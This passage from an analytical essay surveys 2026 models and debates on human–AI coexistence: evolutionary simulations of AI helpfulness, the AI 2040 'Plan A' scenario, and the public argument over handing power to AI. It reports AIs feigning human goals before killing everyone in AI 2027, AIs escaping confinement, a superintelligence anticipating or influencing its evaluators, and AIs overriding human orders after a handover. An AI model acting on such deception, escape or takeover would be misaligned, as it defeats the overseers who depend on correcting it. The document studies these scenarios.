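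| More accurate rescue | 10.4% |
| More frequent failures (1–10% per generation instead of 0.1–5%) | 11.9% |
| Cheaper helping (0.5–5% of earnings instead of 2–50%) | 20.1% |
| All four of these changes | 99.7% |
| Only a reward in ordinary times, worth 20% of earnings | 36.4% |

The 2.4% is not a forecast, because any range for how often the modeled failure occurs is a guess. Nobody has a record of failures of this kind, which eliminate every instance except those someone restores. Comparing the rows is more useful. No single improvement makes success likely, but a modest reward in ordinary times raises the chance more than any of the other four changes.

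### Growing or declining together

Lo and Zhao next let the human capacity to restore AIs, previously independent of population size, rise with the number of humans. More humans can then restore more AIs, which makes helping humans better insurance for AIs, and more help lets the human population grow further. The same loop can also run in reverse until no AIs help and few humans remain.

Lo and Zhao simulated this with a 10% chance of failure, a 20% cost of helping, 98% accuracy, 1.12 offspring in an ordinary generation and enough self-repair to restore half of each lineage. Humans needed 32% of AI instances to help, and the initial share was lower. In one run, five failures in the first human generation held the AI population back. This gave humans time to multiply, the helpful share passed 32% in the fourth human generation, and the human population then grew without limit. In another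 run with the same starting point, only one failure occurred in the first human generation. AIs multiplied quickly, and the human population began to shrink before enough AIs were helping, then declined towards zero.

In 52% of 1,000 runs, the helpful share passed 32% within ten human generations. The runs differed only in their random failures. In this model, a series of early accidents can save humanity by slowing the AIs down while people are still numerous enough to matter to them.

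AIs that cannot repair themselves at all behave differently. Lo and Zhao simulated such a case with 80% accuracy, in which a fifth of instances always help. That is too few to keep the human population from declining. With fewer people to restore them, AIs suffer more from each failure until their own population collapses. Humans then recover, and the cycle can begin again.

Lo and Zhao show that, under their assumptions, completely dependent AIs cannot drive the human population to zero, even if few of them help. This is the part of the model that comes closest to proving Butler right. People would still live through repeated disasters, though, and the proof assumes that the population can recover from any size above zero, while a real population that fell to a dozen people might not recover.

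### A superintelligence would plan

Natural selection in the model is blind and slow. The slowness gives people time but may mislead them. Lo and Zhao simulated AI populations that humans had made helpful by rewarding helpful AIs and restricting the others, then removed the rewards and restrictions. During the first human generation, which spans 50 AI generations, the average helpful share stayed at 87% or more. The populations took a median of 12 to 45 human generations, roughly 300 to 1,300 years, to come close to the shares that selection favoured. One population was heading for a helpful share of 20%, below the 33% that humans needed, and nobody could have predicted this from the early figures.

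AIs that improve themselves would adapt much sooner. In *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, Lo and Zhao (2026) compared three ways a population might adjust after a lasting change in its surroundings. When only one in 10,000 individuals already had the right behaviour, natural selection alone took about 145 generations to remove 99% of the loss in growth. This fell to 22 generations when individuals also learned and passed on their learning, and to 6.2 when they also tried out one new variant of themselves in each generation.

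A superintelligence might not need even that long. It could predict when self-repair would take fewer resources than keeping human goodwill, and prepare for the change while still helping. The conclusion about self-repair therefore seems likely to hold for an AI that plans ahead, but humans would have less warning. Lo and Zhao acknowledge that more capable systems might anticipate selection or influence the institutions that judge them.

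The model also assumes that instances choose independently, which would not be true of a superintelligence that acts as one mind. If all the instances in a lineage do the same thing in each generation, the lineage can no longer protect itself by having only some of them help. Selection then favours either complete helpfulness or none. With the numbers from the first table, lineages of independent instances would keep helping until their self-repair reached about 53% of human capacity. Lineages that act as one would stop at about 16%, but below that level all their instances would help, compared with half or fewer of the independent ones.

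In *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, Harris (2026) raises a more basic doubt about whether selection would find the best behaviour at all. Lo and Zhao assume that behaviour passes faithfully from one generation to the next. Harris lets each AI design successors that may be nothing like it, while humans decide how much computing power each one gets. In his simplest example, every AI designs a single successor that does worse than its parent, and the line's fitness falls to zero. To show that fitness reaches the highest available level, he has to add assumptions, chiefly that every AI has some minimum chance of producing a line of descendants just like itself.

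A planner may also want something other than growth. In Lo and Zhao's paper on adaptation, agents that aim at the wrong target reach it faster when they search harder, and selection may take a very long time to replace them. Similarly, an AI's concern for people might survive for a very long time even if a less caring rival would grow slightly faster. If the AI had no rivals, there would be no alternatives for selection to act on. Dependence matters most when many AIs of roughly equal power compete, and much less under a single guardian.

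### People as a birth rate

Humans in the model do little except reproduce, restore AIs and inherit their parents' habits. Lo and Zhao assume the effect of AI on human numbers rather than deriving it from wages, food or land. They define coexistence as both populations growing without limit, which no planet could support. Population is also a poor measure of how well people live. Many rich countries have low birth rates, so the human population could fall even if AIs served people very well. AIs could also keep a large human population miserable.

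The model's result about public goods is too pessimistic because it assumes that people inherit their habits. In the model, careless people replace careful ones over many generations, but real people can change their behaviour within a week of reading about a disaster. They can also agree to pay for safety together. A government could use taxes to employ inspectors to check AIs, as it does with food.

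The model also has no owners. When a data centre fails today, the company that runs it decides what to restore, and it will probably choose the systems that make it money, which may help customers or may help the company at everybody else's expense. Ownership could also solve part of the public goods problem, because a company that checks its AIs carefully keeps much of the benefit. Lo and Zhao accept that selection may work through such organizations, but they model only populations.

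Governments could use restrictions as well as rescue, but when evaluation is imperfect, strong penalties can favour appearing to behave well over actually doing so.

In *A Co-Evolutionary Theory of Human–AI Coexistence*, Chakraborty (2026) includes governance in the equations and reaches a more hopeful conclusion. In his model, humans and AIs supply each other's needs, while governance restrains conflict and runaway development. If these restraints are strong enough relative to the benefits each side gains from the other's growth, there is exactly one stable state, and society moves toward it from any starting point. Lo and Zhao's model of growth and decline has no such state.

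Chakraborty's simulations of a simpler version with four quantities are less reassuring. Of 1,225 starting points, 52.5% led to coexistence, 40.5% to domination by AI and 7.0% to a state in which neither side gained much. (The 52.5% is close to Lo and Zhao's 52% only by coincidence.) The more developed AI was at the start, the more likely it was to dominate. Removing governance also led to domination by AI, while too much governance stopped AI from developing and left both sides with little benefit.

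Chakraborty is probably right that institutions can stabilize a relationship that would otherwise collapse, and Lo and Zhao leave most institutions out. But in these simulations he treats AI development as a single quantity, with no rival lineages, so a helpful AI never has to compete with one that devotes no resources to people, which is the competition Butler overlooked.

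## A planned coexistence: the AI 2040 scenario

Chakraborty's equations treat governance as a single quantity and leave open what governments would do. The AI Futures Project, a research nonprofit, tried to work that out in detail in *AI 2040*, published in July 2026 by Thomas Larsen, Daniel Kokotajlo and four colleagues. In this year-by-year story, governments delay superintelligence until 2040 and people then live beside it. The writers recommend their proposal, which they call Plan A, without expecting governments to adopt it, but they intend the later events as predictions of what would follow if governments did. In Axios' *First look* (2026), Kokotajlo defended recommending what would be good even when the audience will probably not listen.

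Several of the same people wrote "AI 2027" (April 2025), a forecast with two endings. In one, the leading American company keeps racing against China, and its AIs pretend to share human goals until they no longer need humans, then kill everyone. The AIs keep some creatures engineered from humans, which differ from us about as much as corgis differ from wolves and spend their days approving of whatever the AIs do, but Soares would not count that as survival. In the other ending, the company stops in time, returns to a safer design and builds a superintelligence that obeys a small committee of executives and officials. Everyone else lives well but on the committee's terms, like the subjects of Bess's President Finwood. A commenter on *On Owning Galaxies* expects money to keep its value in such a world, partly because the people in charge are already rich and nobody has time to replace the old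 order. Plan A is meant to avoid both extinction and rule by a committee.

### A decade of confinement

*Introducing Plan A* (2026), by Scott Alexander, a blogger who helped write the scenario, explains how the delay works. The United States and China take joint control of new AI chips, track down about 98.5% of the existing ones and move them to data centres that both sides can inspect. Research becomes public, and each country keeps the means to destroy the other's computing hardware if the deal breaks down. The two governments let AIs improve at an agreed pace until the mid-2030s, when they pause at the level of the best human experts. Billions of these AIs then work, under guard, on how to make a superintelligence trustworthy. The plan avoids a much longer delay because treaties collapse and a secret project using the missing 1.5% of chips might succeed in a little over a decade.

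Humans are safe during the 2030s because they keep the AIs confined. Nobody in the story believes that guards and inspections could hold a superintelligence, so after 2040 people have to rely on it to care about them.

### Living on the dividend

In the scenario, the share of American adults with jobs falls from 62% in 2027 to 8% by 2036–37, according to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*. The economy grows by about 85% in 2032–33, and the treaty limits growth to one doubling a year so that neither country can outgrow the other and overpower it. According to a footnote that a reader quotes under the AI Futures Project's announcement, world output and average real wealth rise about 200-fold over the 2030s, which works out at roughly 70% a year.

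People without jobs live on a "citizen's dividend", which the American government pays to everybody. It rises from $25,000 a year in 2033 to $1.6 million in 2035, a 64-fold increase over a period in which an economy doubling every year would only quadruple. The dividend can rise so fast because the government ties it to the production of computing power, and because the dollar figures account for an extreme fall in prices. People can afford nearly anything that machines make, but the figures don't reliably indicate whether someone could buy a house by the sea.

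Medicine cures many diseases. The economy grows fastest in special economic zones, which all the treaty's members monitor. The zones also keep the largest factories away from people's homes. Other countries get access to the AIs and a share of the wealth, though they have little say in the treaty.

Many readers doubted that change would come this fast. In the discussion under the AI Futures Project's post, one reader with long experience of industrial sites wrote that even folding sheet metal is extremely hard for a machine to learn, and that permits and supplies would delay self-building factories for years. He may well be right about the dates, but if robots spread more slowly, people would also keep their jobs longer and need a dividend later. Another reader accepted the figures but thought most people would not want to live in such a world, even with a million dollars a year. He thought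 they would rather stop at the AI of 2026 and let it spread through the economy over 50 to 100 years.

A third asked whether the government could decide not to pay. By the late 2030s a general strike would stop very little, so people would have to defend their income with their votes. That makes their income less secure than that of Hanson's retired humans, who own shares, but the payments cover far more people.

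The story includes little about people becoming more intelligent themselves, which several readers thought was a serious omission. One author replied that he does not expect brain implants to achieve much in time. He thought that raising the whole population's IQ by 45 points would take at least 40 years, even if attitudes changed very quickly, and that smarter people might just build superintelligence sooner. If he is right, most people living when the first superintelligence arrives will have minds like ours.

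### Who has the final say

Until about 2040, elected politicians and the Chinese leadership make the decisions, with a great deal of advice. Voters and officials use AI forecasters with good track records to learn which policies are likely to work, and Alexander credits these forecasters with reviving a political system that had grown sluggish. A reader asked whether this protects anyone from manipulation. If each person relies on an AI to see through other AIs' arguments, the persuasion continues between the AIs.

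Once everybody is very certain that the AIs share human aims, governments hand them what Alexander calls the "sovereignty layer", while humans keep the "policy layer". A president still makes the daily decisions, but if he attempts a coup or orders a nuclear strike for no reason, the AI that controls the missiles refuses. Alexander argues that the remaining dangers, such as nuclear war or a broken treaty, would by then come from badly behaved people.

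These AIs have a narrower job than most guardians. They would let a country adopt a foolish tax, whereas Williamson's humanoids would not let Underhill drive. But someone has to judge whether an order is ordinary policy or part of a coup, and in a dispute that will be whoever controls the weapons. The Turkish army long regarded itself as the protector of the constitution, and it removed elected governments in 1960 and 1980. Alexander answers that AIs with the right aims would not stretch their role as generals do. He says openly that humans in 2040 still control policy because the AIs let them. One reader wondered whether humans had already been disempowered by 2031.

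The story moves from this handover to superintelligence almost at once. Alexander says this is only for the sake of the narrative, and that if the AIs asked to take until 2100 to be sure of their work, people should let them. In *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, Zvi would also prefer a slower handover, as would the AI researcher Richard Ngo, who advised on the plan. One reader asked why anyone needs to hurry if everything is so orderly by 2038.

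Before the handover, humans also debate which values to give the AIs. Alexander thinks the most likely result is that each country chooses its own values, or leaves the choice to companies and individuals, and that the AIs then settle any conflicts by bargaining in ways nobody can follow. People would therefore be unable to check what the AIs representing them had conceded.

### What the AIs are owed

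The AIs that do the work in the 2030s are also weaker minds. They contribute tens of billions of researcher-years from inside guarded data centres, and AIs from rival companies watch everything they do. Researchers make some of them untrustworthy in order to study them. If these AIs have feelings, most of the thinking beings in the scenario are held captive.

Under Plan A, humans are ready to trade with AIs that escape or come close to escaping, instead of treating them purely as enemies. A reader pointed out that this rewards AIs that do not share human aims and seems to offer nothing to those that do. Someone replied that a well-aligned AI wants what people want, so people would repay it mostly by doing what they already intended. One author nevertheless agreed that people should reward well-aligned AIs too, because many AIs would fall between the two kinds, and said that the details need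 more research.

The first reader was not fully reassured. He feared that developers might come to trust an AI only if it thought it dangerous for AIs to want anything for themselves. The AIs that qualified for a reward would then never ask for one. He also noted that in both of the authors' examples, the benefit went to someone other than the AI that had earned it.

John Wittle, whom Zvi quotes, goes further. He complains that the humans treat the AIs as hostile to the very end and never give them real standing, yet expect them to cooperate. Zvi replies that humans will have no bargaining power after the handover, so whether they cooperate from then on is irrelevant. That seems right about the years after 2040, but it does not fully answer Wittle, who is also talking about the years before, when humans have nearly all the power and the AIs are learning how humans use it. Salib and Goldstein's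 case for giving AIs legal rights applies to that earlier period.

### A share of the sky

An epilogue and a supplement on space governance describe how people divide up the rest of the universe. The authors moved this material out of the main text because they feared that a discussion of how to auction galaxies would put off policymakers in Washington.

In the epilogue, everyone receives a claim on space. One reader estimated each claim at about a ten-billionth of everything within reach. On Toby Ord's estimate of the reachable universe, that would be one or two galaxies. Owners can sell their claims for property on Earth. Under one proposal, 10% of the resources would go to people who had behaved altruistically. Options in the supplement include making people wait before they can sell and releasing the resources in stages, with a tenth now, a tenth in a century and a tenth in a millennium.

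The trade between galaxies and Earth could suit unmodified humans rather well. Someone who doesn't want to leave Earth might trade a galaxy for a valley in Wales, and after enough of these trades, much of the Earth would belong to people who wanted to live on it. But that depends on the price and on whether current landowners want galaxies.

Certain rights apply everywhere, including bans on slavery and torture. One defender compared this to religious toleration, which ended a long series of wars by letting each side live in a way the other thought terrible. Critics replied that the bans are far too weak, since a settler could obey both and still raise millions of people to believe whatever he chose. Wei Dai, a longtime writer on these questions, pointed out that a believer could ask an AI to keep him faithful forever, and that others might do the same to prove their loyalty.

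Enforcement is harder still. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) observes that if an aggressor conquered an occupied galaxy, its neighbours might not hear of it for millions of years. Punishing crimes afterwards can't work over such distances. The alternative described in the title is to send a superintelligent guard with every spacecraft. The weaker minds in a distant colony would then depend entirely on their guard, because no appeal could reach Earth in time.

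Even a ban on torture requires a definition of torture. The supplement leaves the exact limits to superintelligent AIs, since they depend on questions such as what makes an experience bad. A reader asked why AIs able to solve that problem would not also solve the rest of moral philosophy before anyone signed a treaty. He also thought the story treated skill in philosophy as an automatic result of intelligence.

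The author who replied accepted most of this. He thought the AIs might be able to solve nearly all such problems, and that in practice people should mostly leave these matters to them by then. The team had described auctions and treaties because they wanted something more concrete than "handoff to the AIs". He also admitted that making AIs this good at philosophy may be very difficult and may not happen by default, and he wished the team had thought about it more carefully. The team hopes many people will make progress on it during the years they spend with AIs of roughly human ability.

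This admission matters more than the details of any auction because nobody can directly test a theory of what makes experiences bad. If a superintelligence held a subtly mistaken theory, it would out-argue any human critic, and it would be advising every delegate at the negotiations.

### A rich underclass

*Contra the AI 2040 epilogue on permanent inequality*, posted on the forum LessWrong in July 2026, accepts nearly all of the plan but objects to letting people use property on Earth to buy claims. Its author argues that those who were rich before AI would end up owning much of the universe for good, and everyone else would form a permanent underclass, although a rich one by the standards of 2026. He still places the scenario somewhere between the 95th and 99th percentile of how well he expects things to go, and says he would be grateful for it.

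He argues that people stand to lose years of life. A person soon has enough mansions, but someone who lives as a mind on a computer can turn more energy into more years almost without limit. The owner of a thousand galaxies could live about a thousand times as long as the owner of one, simply because of how wealth happened to be distributed in one particular decade.

The arithmetic is reasonable, but the years may not be worth the same to everyone. Vinge expected that a mind that never grew would eventually start repeating itself, and even one galaxy would last such a mind far beyond that point. The inequality would mostly hurt those who wanted to keep growing, so it would help determine who could reach the level of a superintelligence.

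The critic also worries about the argument's effects in the present. He expects that as it spreads, people will forget the condition that everyone must be rich and remember only that a permanent underclass is acceptable. People who believe their position will become permanent when powerful AI arrives also have a strong reason to grab what they can beforehand, and to fight safety rules that might delay their reward. The supplement itself warns that people who expect a division by bargaining power will compete for position instead of cooperating to reduce the danger. The critic does not think a prize for altruists would change this, because people would soon learn to look altruistic.

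One of his two remedies is to forbid people to sell, pledge or lease their share of space, as many countries forbid the sale of organs. He compares the epilogue's freely tradable claims to the vouchers that Russians received for state companies after the Soviet Union fell. Most people sold theirs cheaply, and within a decade a few owners controlled the companies.

The comparison is useful but imperfect, because many Russians sold out of desperation for money, and nobody receiving a dividend of $1.6 million would be desperate. People might still sell out of impatience, since the nearest large galaxy is 2.5 million light years away and will produce nothing for its owner for at least 2.5 million years. One reader of the scenario doubted that there would be enough money on Earth to persuade more than a small minority to sell. If that reader is right, the underclass would hardly form. A drawback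 of banning transfers completely is that parents could not pass any of their share to children born after the division.

His other remedy is to leave most of space unassigned. People would divide everything within 1,000 light years now, and later generations would allocate each further 1,000-light-year shell through some contest or civic process. The first shell lies well inside our own galaxy, so today's fortunes would buy only some nearby stars. The main advantage is that people could correct a bad rule before the next round.

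A reader replied that people could easily win the contests by copying themselves, and suggested counting all the copies of a person as one. Such a rule can turn out badly, as it does for Stross's Amber, who is ruined by her other copy's debts.

Another reader thought the critic was too optimistic, because the rich would use the power their property gives them to take still more. The critic accepted that this could happen, and said his point was that a permanent underclass would be bad even if it didn't. (*On Owning Galaxies* doubts that superintelligences would respect anyone's property rights at all.) A third reader was more hopeful about redistribution, which both the critic and the plan treat as politically out of reach. This reader argued that people now defend inequality because they think it rewards work, because they think markets need it, or because they hope to be rich one day themselves,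 and that these reasons will disappear once machines do all the work. The argument is persuasive about what voters would want in 2040, but wanting redistribution would help them only if they could still change the rules, and permanent property rights are meant to stop later voters from doing so.

### Too many things must go right

Marius Hobbhahn, who leads the safety lab Apollo Research, at first thought that too many unlikely things had to go right for Plan A to work. He then decided that this showed how hard the problem is, and that the plan was the best one available. Zvi argues that any detailed story about the future, including the true one, contains many events that seemed improbable beforehand. His example is the 2020 pandemic, when governments took steps within weeks that had looked impossible in January.

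That is a fair defence of telling a story, but a plan depends on particular events and fails if different surprising ones happen instead. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* gives a 5–20% chance that governments adopt something like Plan A, and about a 15% risk of catastrophe even if they do. Together these imply about a 4–17% chance that the plan is adopted and avoids catastrophe.

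Some readers doubted that the pause could last. A commenter on *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* recalled that in "AI 2027" an AI did ten years' worth of research on controlling its successor in two months. Millions of expert AIs working for years might discover superintelligence even if nobody wanted it. Another reader said the story resembled science fiction in which the takeover is delayed so that humans can have more adventures. One of the authors answered that confinement should work up to the level of top experts if companies have to prove their safety and are in no hurry, and that governments should pause at a lower level if it would fail at that one.

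Soares thinks the danger lies in the research itself. He calls the scenario the best concrete vision of a good future he has seen, but expects humans and AIs working together to converge on wrong answers about how to make a superintelligence safe. He thinks the honest answer would probably be to stop, and that people would be unlikely to listen. He hopes that attempting Plan A might produce enough evidence to persuade governments to shut down AI development.

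The journalist Timothy B. Lee rejects the premise because he does not believe superintelligence would be nearly all-powerful. Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, is unsure whether Lee is right. He thinks Plan A would be a mistake if AI turns out to be an ordinary technology. If superintelligence is close, he thinks the plan is naive, but less naive than any alternative. *Plan A by AI 2040*, a mostly favourable review, predicts that the real future will be harder for humans to understand than the story suggests. That is likely, since the scenario's writers, like Vinge, had to write something people could follow.

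Ryan Greenblatt, one of the six authors, points out that governments could carry out Plan A badly or only partly and still gain from it. This is true of the treaty, because inspecting most of the chips is better than inspecting none, and negotiators can fix a weak clause the next year. It is much less true of 2040, because once the AIs control the weapons, humans can correct a mistake only if the AIs agree that it was one.

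## The 2026 argument over handing power to AI

In October 2026, Scott Alexander, who helped write AI 2040, defended its last step in an essay, "Against Against Handover". A handover is a deliberate transfer by humans of lasting control over society to AI. By the end of November, leaders at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta were arguing about the idea in public. Company rivalry explains part of the quarrel, but there is also disagreement about how weaker minds should live beside stronger ones. Some people think it would be enough for an AI to look after us well, while others think we would also need to be able to refuse its decisions.

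### Government as a service

Alexander argues that government is a service and that machines can take over services. On this view, people want safe streets and fair courts but don't need to provide them themselves, just as a passenger doesn't need to fly the plane.

Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reports a similar argument about self-driving cars. Its supporters say that once statistics show the cars are safer than human drivers, people should logically drive far less, if at all. They apply the same reasoning to curing diseases and preventing disasters, and conclude that refusing to hand over control would become irrational or even unethical.

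The comparison with cars is weaker than it seems. Self-driving cars make millions of journeys, so a city can compare their accidents with those of human drivers and ban the cars if they do badly. Nobody would have such a record for an AI that was about to govern a country. It could earn a good reputation in smaller jobs, such as running a town's planning office, but people could still dismiss it from those. Its conduct there would be weak evidence of what it would do once it controlled an army and nobody could dismiss it.

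Government also differs from other services because it decides what counts as good service. An airline passenger chooses where to go and can sue the airline. If the airline also chose the destinations and ran the courts, a good safety record would be less reason to trust it.

### Five forms of handover

Alexander distinguishes five forms of handover, from the weakest to the strongest, and their names suggest how much each would leave to humans.

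The term "Kemalist AI" refers to Kemal Atatürk, the founder of the Turkish republic, and to the army that watched over it. The term fits the arrangement in AI 2040, where AIs intervene only against coups and similar disasters. Humans would still run ordinary politics, including having the right to pass bad laws.

Under "President Claude", named after Anthropic's AI, a machine would hold the highest office. Humans would presumably keep other institutions, such as a legislature and courts. They might also be able to choose a different president next time, if the machine agreed to leave office.

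A "Parliament of Angels" suggests that many AIs would make the laws together. Humans would no longer legislate, and their influence would depend on how far each AI represented somebody's wishes.

Political philosophers use "night watchman" for a state that only protects people from violence, theft and fraud. An AI "Night Watchman" would presumably leave people to run their own lives and communities, perhaps with less interference than any present government. But no human institution could overrule it on the few matters it enforced. If so, people might be freer from day to day under a Night Watchman than under President Claude, but less able to change the system.

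In the strongest form, "God", humans keep only what the AI chooses to leave them. In *Handing over humanity*, Teslo (2026) believes Alexander favours this form, though she admits she may have misunderstood him. She quotes him as saying that if people were satisfied that a godlike AI shared their aims, he would "rather let it choose its own direction for itself and for humanity". He suggests telling it to arrange the world as it sees fit. The Minds of Banks's Culture have roughly this much power, though they let people vote.

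All five forms depend mainly on care, one of the six reasons for survival. A Kemalist AI that controlled the weapons could turn itself into a God at any time, so the weaker forms protect people only from an AI that respects its limits. That protection is still worth having, because an AI might keep its word and yet be slightly wrong about what makes a life good. People could ignore that opinion under a Kemalist AI, but would have to live by it under a God.

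### Consent, democracy and being useful

Ruxandra Teslo published her reply in November 2026, three weeks after moving to San Francisco. She begins with a conversation with a man who builds AI at one of the large companies. He told her that he didn't prefer permanent rule by a hopefully benevolent AI, but could see no other outcome once superintelligence existed. He still thought it much better than everyone dying.

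Teslo asks what role the consent of most of humanity would play. Alexander's condition is that "we" determine to our own satisfaction that the AI is aligned, but at most a few thousand researchers and officials would be able to do that. This objection is the hardest to answer because it would apply even if the AI were perfectly kind. A worldwide referendum would help, but the losing side would have to live under the AI too, as would everyone born afterwards. Teslo also doubts that anyone could ever establish that an AI was benevolent, which would leave Alexander's condition unmet.

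She finds it hard to see what democracy would mean once we no longer decide the direction of civilization. We would lose that decision under a God and probably under a Parliament of Angels, but less so under a Kemalist AI, since voters would still choose the government and its policies. Many democracies already put some things beyond the reach of a majority. Germany's constitution, for example, forbids any amendment that would abolish democracy or the protection of human dignity, though Germans enforce that rule on one another rather than relying on an AI to do it.

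Teslo also complains that nobody has a satisfying account of how people would remain useful to one another. This is a fair worry about superintelligence, but a weak argument against handover in particular. If machines did all the work, a country that kept its human politicians would have almost as many people with nothing to do as one that handed power to AI.

Teslo separates supporters of handover from a smaller group who would accept humanity's disappearance if something better replaced it. She quotes the essayist Ginevra Lily Davis, who calls humans a "bootloader", the small program that starts a computer and then gives way to the main system. Elon Musk used the same word in October 2026, when he described the spread of superintelligence to the stars as a success for a "biological bootloader". Coexistence in such a future would require humans to survive, and Musk's post left unclear whether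 they would.

*Would the Singularity Foment War?* (Torres, 2026) quotes an open letter to the psychologist Steven Pinker in which Alexander writes that banning smarter-than-human AI forever would condemn us to "a permanent civilizational childhood or an early grave". The early grave is a serious point, because a superintelligence might cure diseases that people could not. But childhood is an odd objection from someone defending handover, because people living under a God would be looked after and overruled for their own good by someone wiser, much as children are.

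### Labradors and babies

Two public figures have also compared humans living alongside superintelligence to dependants. Musk has said for more than a decade that superintelligence would make humans "like pet Labradors". At a conference in August 2025, the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said the only case he knew of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one was a baby and its mother. He proposed building something like a maternal instinct into AI, though he admitted he did not know how.

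People keep Labradors for company, so a Labrador's safety depends on its being likeable. Breeders have made the dogs likeable over many generations by choosing which ones have puppies, and most owners decide whether their own dog has any. An AI that kept humans as pets might similarly prefer humans who were easy to live with. Musk also sees other possibilities, and he backs technology that would connect human brains to computers and help people keep up with AI.

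A mother cares for her baby whether or not it is good company, because evolution gave her a strong desire to protect it. The baby can also get her out of bed by crying. The comparison assumes that engineers could give an AI an equally strong desire without the shared genes and long evolution that produced the mother's. Alexander's "God" depends on the same assumption. If it holds, humans would be safer than pets, because their care wouldn't depend on staying charming.

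But a baby controls its mother only in a narrow sense. It can summon her, but it has no say in where the family lives. A good mother also wants her child to grow up and eventually argue with her as an equal. However devoted a superintelligence was to humans, they could never do that with it unless it helped them become more intelligent.

Both comparisons also leave out the other people who can take a dog away from an owner who beats it, or a baby away from a mother who neglects it. If there were only one superintelligence, no one else would be strong enough to intervene.

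### What the company leaders said

Dean Ball, head of strategic futures at OpenAI, said in a lecture at Harvard in October that the AI industry had largely accepted a future in which machines take increasing control of governments and companies. He published a version of the lecture in November as *The Silent Consensus* (Ball, 2026), noting that the views were his own. According to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026), he told the audience that people in the industry accept this future because they think it is inevitable, not because they think it is good. Teslo's acquaintance accepts it for the same reason.

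On November 25, Mills of Axios reported a consensus among some Anthropic employees that humans will safely transfer authority to superintelligent AI, and that in many cases they ought to. She cited unnamed people familiar with internal discussions. She also mentioned an old company slide, made public during litigation, that described a "utopia ruled by god in a box". The phrase is hard to interpret because a god in a box sounds like Tegmark's "enslaved god", which somebody else controls, but a god that rules a utopia is a guardian.

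Mills listed past remarks by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. In February 2026, Amodei said that where lives or safety are at stake, "we really want to turn it over" to AI. In 2024, he imagined AIs leading scientific research and giving orders to humans. In an essay that year, he described a possible economy in which AIs distribute resources according to what they think it makes sense to reward in people, perhaps on principles derived from human values. He has also said that in many cases humans will want to stay in charge even if they make worse decisions.

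Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. Castro (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* that he wrote that AI should remain subject to legitimate democratic processes. He added that neither efficiency nor security could justify giving up "legitimacy or self-determination". He compared the question to the old argument about autocracy, that deciding faster does not give a ruler the right to rule. According to a Chinese report, 凤凰网's *Anthropic CEO怒斥“让AI接管人类意志”说法荒谬，顺手讽刺同行全在演戏* (2026), he said that this argument applies word for word to government by AI.

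Amodei's argument answers Alexander directly. If government were only a service, a more efficient autocrat would be an improvement, which most people in democracies don't believe. Alexander could reply that people object to autocrats largely because autocrats turn out to be cruel or incompetent, and that an AI shown to be neither would be a new case. Anyone who would still refuse the rule of a wise and kind dictator, as Bess's centenarian from a democracy would, should find Amodei's argument convincing.

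Other leaders had already opposed handing power to AI. Alexandr Wang, who heads AI at Meta, wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". He also found it hard to imagine humans controlling an AI that was free to keep improving itself. Sam Altman of OpenAI told a conference in November that a gradual handover was a "terrible idea". Amodei complained that rivals repeat slogans about human control "without actually doing anything different in their products" (Mills 2026, *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*).

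### Should anyone believe the denial?

Axios stood by its report. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) noted that Amodei's post did not address his earlier remarks. On December 5, Williams (2026) argued in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him* that it is reasonable to infer from Amodei's writing that he supports handover. Williams added that other leaders at Anthropic have been much more explicit.

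The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz disagrees in *Being Against Handoverism* (2026). He found that the denial matches everything else he knows Amodei has said in public. The closest he found to a contrary statement was the slide, which he dates to 2023 and doubts the company ever fully approved. He also objects to Mills's wording, because people already give an AI some decision-making power whenever they let it write a program.

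Mowshowitz seems to be right about Amodei's stated position. The 2024 passage about distributing resources describes one possible economy among others, without recommending it. But Amodei can only speak for himself, so his denial doesn't refute Mills's claim about some of Amodei's employees. Neither he nor Mowshowitz can show what the company would do if it had a superintelligence it trusted.

### Governing and completing a task

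Amodei's defence depends on distinguishing AI that governs society from AI that completes a task from beginning to end, such as driving a car, designing a cancer drug or writing software. He thinks automating more of this work is clearly desirable in many cases and will save many lives, though companies may need to slow it where it threatens a great many jobs.

The distinction is clear for a car, whose passenger still decides where to go, but much less clear for his earlier example of AIs that decide how to reward people. Deciding who gets what is a large part of what governments do, though an official might call it a task with an input and an output. A weapon that selects its own targets is also hard to classify. Amodei has said that democracies might eventually need fully autonomous weapons if their enemies use them first.

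An AI can also end up governing because people give it one task after another, without anybody deciding that it should govern. Suppose a finance ministry lets an AI forecast revenue, then draft the budget, then answer the minister's questions about it. The minister still signs the budget, as the delegates in Bess's Security Council do, but is less and less able to disagree with it. Mowshowitz quotes a related point from a commentator at OpenAI who writes as "roon". Roon wrote that it is easy to oppose handover in principle, but organizations keep giving more of themselves to the machines because those that do so succeed. For example, a bank that checked every loan by hand would lose customers to one that did not.

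The historian Yuval Noah Harari fears a similar result. Castro quotes him as saying that within five to twenty years people may have no idea what is happening in finance, politics or science. People would then be disempowered without any handover, so a promise not to hand over society would not have prevented it.

Amodei's own limit is recursive self-improvement, in which AIs build the next generation of AIs. He argues that if they did this with too little supervision, their abilities could grow faster than people could control or adapt to. In early November, Anthropic published its position that letting Claude build the next frontier model by itself would be unsafe without substantial human oversight and understanding. This is a better place for a limit than the word "task", because inspectors could check it. But Anthropic is already close to this limit. According to The Straits Times, it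 has said that Claude wrote more than 90% of the company's code in September. The safety lab Apollo Research wants companies to report to governments how much of the work of building AIs they have automated.

### Is there an alternative?

Mowshowitz thinks most leaders of AI companies know people do not want a handover, but they have nothing better to offer. He thinks every alternative he knows of is worse or too unstable to last, except not building superintelligence.

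As an alternative, the computer scientist Boaz Barak wants humans to stay in control by using AIs to monitor other AIs. The trustworthy AIs would have to stay far enough ahead of the rest to keep them from becoming able to endanger the world. Mowshowitz calls Barak's post excellent of its kind and thinks it proves his own point. Barak accepts that humans would quickly lose control on the present path. His proposal needs a cap on the speed of progress, and he does not know a good way to set or enforce one. Even if the proposal worked, people would depend on trustworthy AIs that were stronger than anything else in the world, an arrangement that resembles Alexander's Night Watchman.

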